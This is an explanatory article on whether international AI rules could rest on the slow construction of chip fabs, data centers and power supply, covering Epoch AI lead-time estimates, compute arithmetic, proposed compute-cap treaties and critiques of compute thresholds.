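# Construction lead times of chip fabs, data centers and power supply as a basis for AI rules

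## How AI computing capacity is built, and what a rule could be tied to

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as chatbots and image generators run on specialized processors, usually called AI chips. Developers use thousands of these chips at once to train a model, fitting it to very large amounts of data, and need more to run the model for users. Making and running the chips requires factories, manufacturing machines, data centers and a lot of electricity. Companies replace their best models within months, while much of this equipment takes years to build. Some writers on AI governance conclude that governments should tie international rules to the equipment rather than the models, because such rules would stay relevant for longer. Others reply that some of the equipment is now built quickly, that many chips already exist, and that better methods keep reducing the hardware a given model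 needs.

### From lithography machine to power supply

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of very short wavelength to print a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, which weigh around 165 tons each. They go to leading-edge fabs, the factories that make chips with the most advanced manufacturing processes in commercial use. The most important of these fabs for AI chips belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI and its hardware. TSMC makes chips that other firms design. Nvidia is the largest designer, with over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon and AMD also send their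 designs to TSMC. The Chinese company Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Its chips made up roughly 6 percent of the 2025 total.

The wafer from the fab carries only the logic, the part that computes. An AI processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins logic and memory in one module, a step called advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon whose wiring gives them short, very dense connections. Conventional packaging cannot reach that density, so a shortage of advanced packaging lines can delay chips even when their other parts are ready.

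Server makers mount the finished modules in racks. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's revenue that firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of them. A standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that doesn't run AI. Air cannot remove that much heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, operators usually run liquid through metal plates on the chips and expel the heat through large chillers outside the building.

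The data center houses the racks and connects them into clusters, sets of AI chips that work on one task. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. According to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

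Electricity comes last, and the size of a country's grid matters more than any one supplier. Companies connect their data centers to the grid, build their own power plants, or do both. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much power as Seattle's population uses. It starts on gas turbines at the site and adds a grid connection as it grows. Epoch AI expected AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average US generation and 2.5 percent of China's, but half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

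### What a lead time measures

Lead time is the time from the decision to build or order something until it works at the planned capacity. For a fab, it includes permits, construction, delivery and installation of the machines, and a ramp-up in which engineers raise both the output and the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. These stages overlap because a company can apply for permits before it has the money and order machines during construction, so the total lead time is shorter than the sum of the stages.

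Published figures tend to cover only some of these parts. In April 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and "another one to two years to ramp it up", as quoted by SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports the same remark as one to two more years to *begin* mass production. These end points differ, because a fab that has begun mass production may still be well short of its planned output. The choice of end point can change a lead time by more than a year. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but TSMC scheduled commercial production for the second half of 2027.

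Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates lead times from about half a year for buying chips to four or five years for a new leading-edge fab. It measures a fab's lead time from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it to some point between the first chips and full capacity. Epoch AI concedes that both ends are vague. The often-quoted average of about two and a half years for US fabs between 2010 and 2020 covers only construction, not permits. A company that only adds machines to an existing fab waits 12 to 18 months for delivery, and installation and ramp-up bring the total to about two years.

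Data centers are difficult to tie a rule to because companies open them one building at a time. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but "in operation" can mean that the first building is running while the last is still under construction.

These lead times apply to new capacity. Existing plants produce chips in weeks, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of 12 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. The years needed to build a plant matter only once existing plants are full and customers cannot take capacity from one another. In the second half of 2025, the four largest US designers of AI chips consumed nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, so making more AI chips required more memory plants. The same four used only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Makers of phones, personal computers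 and network equipment bought much of the rest, and an AI firm that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker. The long lead time of a logic fab therefore did not yet determine the pace of AI chip production in those years, though Epoch AI expects logic capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

### Operations, chips, stock and flow

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is an amount: the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs, for instance over a whole training run. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. A simple product links them:

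training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI gives the example of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A hundred H100s running for two months at 30 percent utilization perform about 10²³ FLOP, and a thousand perform about 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, a developer reaches 10²⁶ FLOP with 100,000 H100s in two months, or with 50,000 in four. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap on FLOP/s therefore slows a developer down without limiting the total FLOP it can accumulate over time, while a cap on total FLOP can apply even to a long run on modest hardware.

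Chips differ so much in speed that counting them says little about computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it rests on specifications on paper. Running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so capacity for running models can grow much faster than computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A rule written in FLOP/s would have missed much of that growth.

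The stock is the chips and sites that already exist, and the flow is what companies add each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled during 2025 and that the flow that year was 2.7 times the flow in 2024. These figures include delivered chips that are not yet installed, and they do not subtract retired chips.

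The quarterly flow of new computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, according to a count Epoch AI published in October 2026. If growth had always run at 2.5 times a year, the latest two years of deliveries would make up about 84 percent of the stock. A rule that covered only new chips would therefore cover most of the world's capacity fairly soon. But a rule that froze deliveries at the latest quarter's level would still let the stock grow by about 80 percent over the next four quarters.

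### The pacing objection

Governments need years to agree on an international rule and bring it into force, while AI changes within months. The pacing objection is that an international rule for AI is therefore out of date by the time it takes effect.

How long an agreement takes depends on the states and the subject, but Epoch AI has measured how quickly one leading AI model replaces another. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index through June 2026. Epoch AI found that these models led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Talks that opened the day Claude 3 Opus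 took the lead and finished in June 2026 would have taken only 28 months, but 16 leading models would have been overtaken in that time.

The count somewhat overstates the turnover. It is based on models rather than companies, so it includes cases where a developer overtakes itself, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. It also includes any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. But the small rises add up to a clear difference between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161 in April 2026. The confidence intervals of the two scores do not overlap.

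Hardware changes more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years for leading designs since Nvidia's V100. That is nearly 30 times as long as seven weeks, although the two figures measure different things.

Not every rule about hardware lasts. A new leader at the top of the index makes a rule obsolete only if the rule names particular models. A rule for all models above some level still applies, but the level becomes outdated over time. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, warn that thresholds can become outdated fairly quickly, including both the lists of chips in export controls and the amount of FLOP used in training. They want any such rule to include a schedule of reviews. Using a physical quantity is therefore not enough to answer the pacing objection, because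 the answer depends on which quantity the rule uses.

### Three tests for a physical anchor

A physical anchor is a physical quantity that lawmakers tie a rule to because they expect it to change slowly. To remain useful for years, the quantity has to pass three tests: it changes slowly, outsiders can observe it, and it still tracks the capability that the rule is about. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) provides much of the case that hardware could pass. It argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable and quantifiable, governments can deny people access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated. The paper calls that supply chain "highly inelastic", meaning that output responds little to demand.

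Computing capacity can grow quickly even when each project has a long lead time. Large data centers take a year or two to build, yet the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI reports, because companies started many projects at once and each was bigger than the last. A long lead time gives regulators early notice of growth, but it keeps total capacity steady only if builders cannot run more projects in parallel, which depends on who supplies the machines and how many they can make.

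Data centers are easier to observe than chips. The chillers around a large data center show up in satellite images, and Epoch AI had used such images and permit records to locate an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity, at 86 sites, by September 2026. That is a large share for an outside group without inspection rights, though more than half remained unlocated. Individual chips are harder to track. According to Epoch AI, estimates of the capacity smuggled into China through the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the median of 660,000 would be about a third of all AI computing capacity in the country.

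The weakest point in tying a rule to hardware is the link between hardware and capability. Scientific progress keeps lowering the computation that any given ability requires, and Heim and colleagues think that how much this weakens a rule depends on the rule's purpose. Hardware remains a fair guide to the most capable models of the day as long as more computation yields better models, since only a few developers can afford the largest runs. It is a worse guide to a fixed ability that someone could misuse, because the hardware needed for that ability shrinks every year. Some abilities never needed much computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than any human, was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

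These demands conflict along the supply chain. Fabs and lithography machines change slowly and are hard to hide, but most leading-edge wafers have gone into products other than AI chips, so the number of fabs is a poor measure of AI capacity. Data center power, measured in megawatts, is more closely tied to AI models and still visible from outside, but the computation each megawatt supports increases as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. The number of FLOP a developer uses in a training run is tied even more closely to the model, but it can't be seen in satellite images.

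## The case for tying AI rules to physical supply

An AI model depends on computing hardware, data, algorithms and skilled people. A government that wants a say in who builds powerful models could regulate any of these inputs, or the finished model. Sastry and colleagues compare the four inputs on properties that make something easier to regulate: detectability, excludability (whether governments can deny people access), quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rate hardware high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and skilled people no better than medium on any of them.

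### What makes hardware easier to regulate

Large AI clusters are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. Buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a large allocation of power. But a determined builder might build underground or use another industrial site as cover, and inspectors who find a data center can't tell from that alone which models run inside it.

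Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users can't use the same processing time at once. But anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Inspectors can count chips and look up the speed, memory and connection bandwidth of each type, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

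Concentration makes the other three properties more useful, because a few governments can regulate most of the supply through a few companies. Sastry and colleagues cite US export controls on chipmaking equipment as a sign of what governments can already do.

These properties matter because what AI can do depends on hardware. The computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months over 13 years, a 350-million-fold increase. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers got most of the increase by spending more on larger clusters.

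Sastry and colleagues also argue that regulators should look at how companies build models, not only at how people use them. A finished model runs on far fewer chips than its training required, and someone can leak or steal it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. They compare this approach to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments control the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. However, they do not prescribe particular policies, and they disagree among themselves about which ones would be desirable.

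### Why the supply must also change slowly

None of the four properties concerns time. Chip production could be visible, measurable and controlled by three companies, and still double every year. To answer the pacing objection, supporters of hardware rules must also argue that the supply chain will look much the same when a rule takes effect as it did when talks began.

Sastry and colleagues come close to making this claim. They write that high barriers to entry make supply "difficult to increase quickly" and note that EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also report that companies with budgets in the billions wait months or years for large chip orders. But they warn that the supply chain could change.

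The claim may hold for the companies and factories that produce the chips, but it does not hold for total computing capacity, which tripled in 2025. Suppose governments take three years to agree on a rule, and a new leading-edge fab takes four or five years to reach its planned output. A fab that a company decided to build on the first day of talks would still be one or two years from full production when the talks ended. Negotiators would therefore know in advance about nearly every important fab, including those under construction. A rule that required all of these fabs to report their output would still cover most new AI chips, even if output had multiplied during the talks.

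Long lead times would also make the rule harder to get around, because a country or company that lost access to the existing suppliers could not quickly build its own.

### Epoch AI's estimates of lead times

Epoch AI published a set of lead times by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho on 5 September 2025. They were forecasting AI progress, not proposing rules, and wanted to know how long an AI company has to wait for more computing capacity as its plans get bigger.

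| What the company has to do | Its investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
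| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The dollar figures are the AI company's total investment in computing, not the price of the building. A company investing $300 billion, for example, might want tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, so existing fabs might not be able to meet that demand.

The estimates rest on individual cases and the authors' judgment. For renting, Epoch AI looked at cloud providers, which let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at short notice. Google Cloud asked for six hours' to three days' notice. The half-year estimate for buying chips is based on Meta's six-month wait for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and on analysts' reports of waits of tens of weeks for H100s.

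Edelman and Ho estimate that an ordinary large data center typically takes one to two years to build, although xAI finished its Colossus site, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. For sites of more than a gigawatt, Meta's plans for Hyperion implied four to five years, while the developer Crusoe aimed to expand its Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction. Edelman and Ho chose an estimate near the low end because companies can work on several buildings at once, but their text gives one to three years and their table gives two to three. For power plants, they also chose the low end of the two to six years that the largest US plants had taken, because they expected demand from AI to remove some of the delays.

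Edelman and Ho estimated the time to upgrade a fab by adding up the wait for new machines, installation and ramp-up. For a new fab, they started from the roughly three years that construction was expected to take at TSMC's Arizona site, then added time for permits and other preparation. Federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but Edelman and Ho expected them to be a smaller obstacle under the current US government.

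From these figures they infer that lead times grow by roughly one year for every tenfold increase in computing. The table supports this as an average. Investment rises in four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion, while the lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years. But the increase is uneven. The single tenfold step from an upgraded fab to a new one adds two to three years.

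Edelman and Ho then combine lead times with investor behavior. They think investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Investors will more likely pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see the returns and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity in 2025, which Edelman and Ho estimated was growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace someone would build a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

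Much of that delay depends on investors waiting for returns. A government that treated AI as a matter of national survival might not wait, and the paper mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as a way to shorten lead times. It also notes that robots might one day speed up construction. It acknowledges having little evidence on how much extra spending would shorten lead times. Lead times could also be longer than estimated, because the paper may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers.

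Their figures for how fast lead times grow don't quite match. Their main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but in their caveat about the overall trend they write that it might be only four months "instead of 8 months". Their claim that lead times grow is therefore better supported than their estimate of how fast.

### Whether the estimates still hold

The estimates appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter in which authors give their own views, not necessarily those of the organization. Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the full set. None of the ten issues from late May to late August 2026 has a title that suggests a revision. But Epoch AI has since collected better data on some of the stages. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, January 2026) reported that the large sites in Epoch AI's database took between just over a year and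 about 3.6 years from construction to operation. That range is wider than the one in the table, and it excludes the time between a company's decision to build and the start of land clearing or construction.

The slowdown had not arrived by spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier rate of 2.2, which was based on spending, because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar. But spending was also growing faster. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

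OpenAI could grow this fast partly because it used only a small share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing capacity operating at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production. The long lead times of fabs may therefore matter more to the leading companies in a few years than they do now.

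A lasting slowdown in hardware could also slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing capacity, it finds that AI would reach some milestones years later than past trends suggest. The forecast assumes that AI does not start to improve rapidly through better software alone. Such improvement would weaken a rule about hardware the most.

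### Treaties that rely on hardware

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on civilian and military AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, which could include outside audits and information security. Governments would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate the creation of an international agency to check these reports. They would also practice stopping a training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit. Miotti expects both limits will have to fall as algorithms improve, so governments would meet at least once a year to review them.

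The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a more detailed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would also prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the training.

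Ten H100s could reach the lower limit in about two months. The upper limit, a hundred times higher, is still low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the upper limit. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in other countries. It would use export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against countries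 that tried to build superintelligence.

MIRI's *Summary* bases its proposed agreement on hardware because software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while most AI chips depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's fabs and ASML's machines. Governments would monitor chip factories or close them, and an international technical body would have to approve sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Owners would move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a monitored facility. The agreement also covers existing chips, and it restricts some research because better algorithms would let developers do more with less hardware.

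MIRI does not expect its FLOP limits to last. The technical body could change them as AI develops, its director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days, and governments would review the whole agreement every three years. Both MIRI's design and Miotti's define the prohibition as a FLOP limit, which needs regular revision, and use the hardware to check whether governments comply. The slow pace of the supply chain therefore helps with inspection more than with setting the limit.

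### How long rebuilding would take

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their proposed agreement leaves too many chips in place. A country that broke the agreement could use those chips at once and might reach the forbidden capability before others could respond. Scher and colleagues write that if governments instead decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure.

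They do not show how they got that figure. It is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for a new leading-edge fab, which assumes that a builder can still buy lithography machines and hire experienced engineers. Without ASML and its suppliers, a country would also have to recreate the machines, so a much longer time is plausible. But the decade applies only to a world that has dismantled its AI industry. Scher and colleagues chose a milder agreement that keeps existing chips available for permitted uses, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

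Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July 2026. They still believed the proposal would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but said advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

The enforcement tools also take years to develop and deploy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting chips and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. One of these is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts the chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough chips, a total of five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, Ansari argues, the period in which chip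 manufacturing is concentrated enough for this approach is getting shorter. MIRI's agreement would avoid part of the wait by starting with inspectors who have physical access to the chips.

### What must be true for the case to hold

The case for tying rules to physical supply depends on several conditions:

- The critical machines and factories must stay in a few hands for as long as it takes to negotiate a rule, enforce it and benefit from it. For a treaty that needs meters on chips, that means at least five and a half to eight years from the start of development.
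- A government or company with a lot of money must not be able to shorten lead times drastically, even if it is willing to invest without waiting for returns.
- The chips that already exist must be too few for the forbidden activity, or governments must be able to find and monitor them.
- Dangerous AI must continue to need large amounts of hardware despite better algorithms, or governments must be able to lower the limits quickly enough to keep up.

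## The case that physical limits do not last

People who doubt that physical limits will last give three reasons. Builders with enough money and political support might work much faster. Existing chips might be enough to do whatever a rule forbids. And developers get more out of the same hardware every year, so a limit on hardware may target the wrong quantity. These reasons are independent. Even if nobody could build another fab for ten years, existing chips might be enough to train a dangerous model, and a better training method would reduce the number of chips needed.

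All three matter more if governments negotiate slowly. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the slow creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for an AI inspectorate. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946. Serious talks began in 1953, negotiators agreed on the agency's statute in 1956, and the statute took effect in 1957. Those eleven years are more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for a new leading-edge fab, so a fab that a company decided to build at the start of such a process would be in full production years before the process ended.

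### Money and urgency shorten lead times

Part of any lead time is technical work, such as installing machines and raising yield. The rest is waiting for a permit, a place in a supplier's queue or a decision from investors. Governments and rich companies can shorten the waiting. Epoch AI's estimates are for companies that have to justify each expansion to investors, and even some of these have built much faster than usual, as xAI did with Colossus. A government that broke an agreement, or feared that a rival had, could spend more and ignore its own permit rules, so lead times would be shortest when a treaty depends on them.

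Some people also want policy to shorten lead times. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommended in 2026 that Congress make sure companies can build data centers in the United States. It also recommended that the US government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement on AI. A government that followed both would be preparing limits on AI while speeding up construction.

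Advanced AI could speed up construction too. In *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organization Forethought, argues that under this proposal, called Plan A, a country that destroyed a rival's data centers after a violation would also have to destroy the rival's fabs and robots. Otherwise billions of robots could quickly build new fabs, which could make the chips for new data centers. Nobody has such robots today, so this argument applies to rules meant to last well into the 2030s.

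Money shortens some waits more than others. A government can waive a permit in a day, but it can't buy an EUV machine from a second supplier if none exists. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposes that governments destroy the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for making them, and disperse the teams behind them. The participant expects that rebuilding the supply chain and retraining leading AI models would take 10 to 20 years, even at full speed. Like the "decade or more" of Scher and colleagues, this is a guess, but to answer it the critics would have to show that money can replace lost machines and expertise as well as remove delays.

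### Existing chips may be enough

A rule about new fabs or new chips limits only what companies add. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and wants governments to be able to restrain AI, warns in *The Closing Window* that they may lose track of the hardware. Most AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centers, which inspectors could find, but Barnett argues that a large enough absolute number of untracked chips could still defeat an agreement, because a violator needs only enough for one large training run. If the world's capacity grew tenfold while the untracked share fell by half, five times as much capacity would be untracked. Governments might also stockpile chips in anticipation of a ban, or keep inspectors out of military data centers.

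A stock that keeps growing during an agreement causes a different problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause their most advanced AI development but keep adding chips. One is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Research gets faster as hardware accumulates:

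speed of research = productivity of the current AI × √(computing capacity used for research)

Gan assumes that capacity doubles every six months. After two years it has grown sixteenfold, so the same share of it supports research at four times the speed. Catching up then takes 5.7 months. The time falls by less than a factor of four, partly because the country that is behind also learns from the leader, and in the model extra chips don't speed up that learning.

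As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to monitor the other more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are assumptions, so the exact figures mean little. But the response time shrinks because the agreement lets capacity grow during the pause. An agreement that also stopped new chips would remove that cause, so Gan's model is a reason to limit hardware as well as AI development.

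Forethought makes a similar argument about Plan A, a scenario in which an agreement slows software progress while computing capacity keeps growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times as fast. That figure is a judgment, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. If the agreement collapsed, the explosion would run about 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040, so a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

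Plan A tries to deter violations by making data centers easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centers, because the attacker would expect to lose its own in return, and the violator might already have copied its best model elsewhere.

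The supporter of dismantling the supply chain also argues that most existing chips might fail after about five years of use, so a secret project that could not replace them would gradually lose its computing power. Another participant replies that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter more once everyone else had given theirs up, especially if the project's researchers kept finding better methods.

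### The same hardware yields more every year

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between a model's training computation and its risk is uncertain and changes fast, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), written for policymakers, argues that training computation is a poor guide to capability because developers also improve models through better data, better designs and further work after the main training run. It also argues that capability is a poor guide to risk, which depends as well on how people use a model and what safety work its developer has done.

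Cohere cites a Google system that learned to recognize cats in 2012 using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors. Better hardware explains much of that change, but a rule that counted processors would still have failed. Cohere also notes that Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model more than 20 times its size. This is weaker evidence about training computation, because a small model trained on more data can need as much computation as a larger one. Cohere also objected in 2024 that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States, but Grok 4 exceeded both the following year.

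Hooker has since extended her argument from regulation to the industry's whole strategy. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she challenges the assumption that more computation always produces better AI. Dubach writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that her paper appeared as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware, and that Hooker is either early or "about to be very publicly wrong". A third possibility is that small models could keep overtaking the large models of a few years earlier while the best new models still came from the largest clusters. That would fit the view of Heim and colleagues that hardware tracks the leading models better than it tracks any fixed ability.

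Developers can also gain capability outside the training run that a threshold measures. According to Ansari, they can let a finished model work longer on each problem, train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation.

According to Barnett, as dangerous training comes to need less computation, it would fit under a treaty's limit, so governments would have to lower the limit. It would also fit on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough, limits on computing would probably stop working altogether. It is unclear how soon that might happen, since the estimates Barnett cites for the yearly fall in required computation range from threefold to sixtyfold.

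Hardware limits might slow this progress if researchers needed large clusters to find better methods. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thinks most of the gains depend on scale. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would slow progress dramatically, and recommends combining them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

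Supporters of thresholds accept much of the criticism. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says other measures, including a model's capabilities, are better guides to risk but much harder to assess. It recommends using training computation to decide which models regulators should examine, then testing those models to decide what safeguards they need. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a badly placed threshold does little harm if the developer only has to register the model, but more if the rule prohibits it.

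### Slow stages, revised limits and restrictions on research

Many people who take these objections seriously would still regulate hardware, but only where it changes slowly, and would add other measures to cover what those rules miss. Barnett thinks governments can track new chips more easily than chips that companies have already sold, because so few factories make them. To keep new chips easy to track, he would allow sales of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections. *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, describes auditors in chip factories who make sure new chips go to inspected data centers. Better algorithms do not make that kind of rule obsolete, because it sets no FLOP limit.

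Rules that set a numerical limit need to be revised over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators change limits quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. Cohere also suggests thresholds that change over time. The disagreement is more about how long revisions can keep up with better algorithms and chips than about whether to revise limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware as algorithms and chips improved, or monitor a large amount from the start. Each reduction in the limit would extend the rules to smaller clusters and more owners.

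To slow that process, Barnett would also restrict research, as would Scher and colleagues. Barnett suggests that inspectors interview the relatively few people who can advance the most capable models, but expects this to fail if AI systems can do the research themselves. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms and an international body would decide which ones they could use. Forethought objects that the banned methods would accumulate, and that a violator could then use them all at once.

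The participant who wants to dismantle the supply chain doubts that regulators could judge algorithms at all. In an imagined example, an Indian company publishes a training method that seems only to make its AI pleasant to use but also makes it more capable. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Physical objects such as fabs seem easier for governments to control.

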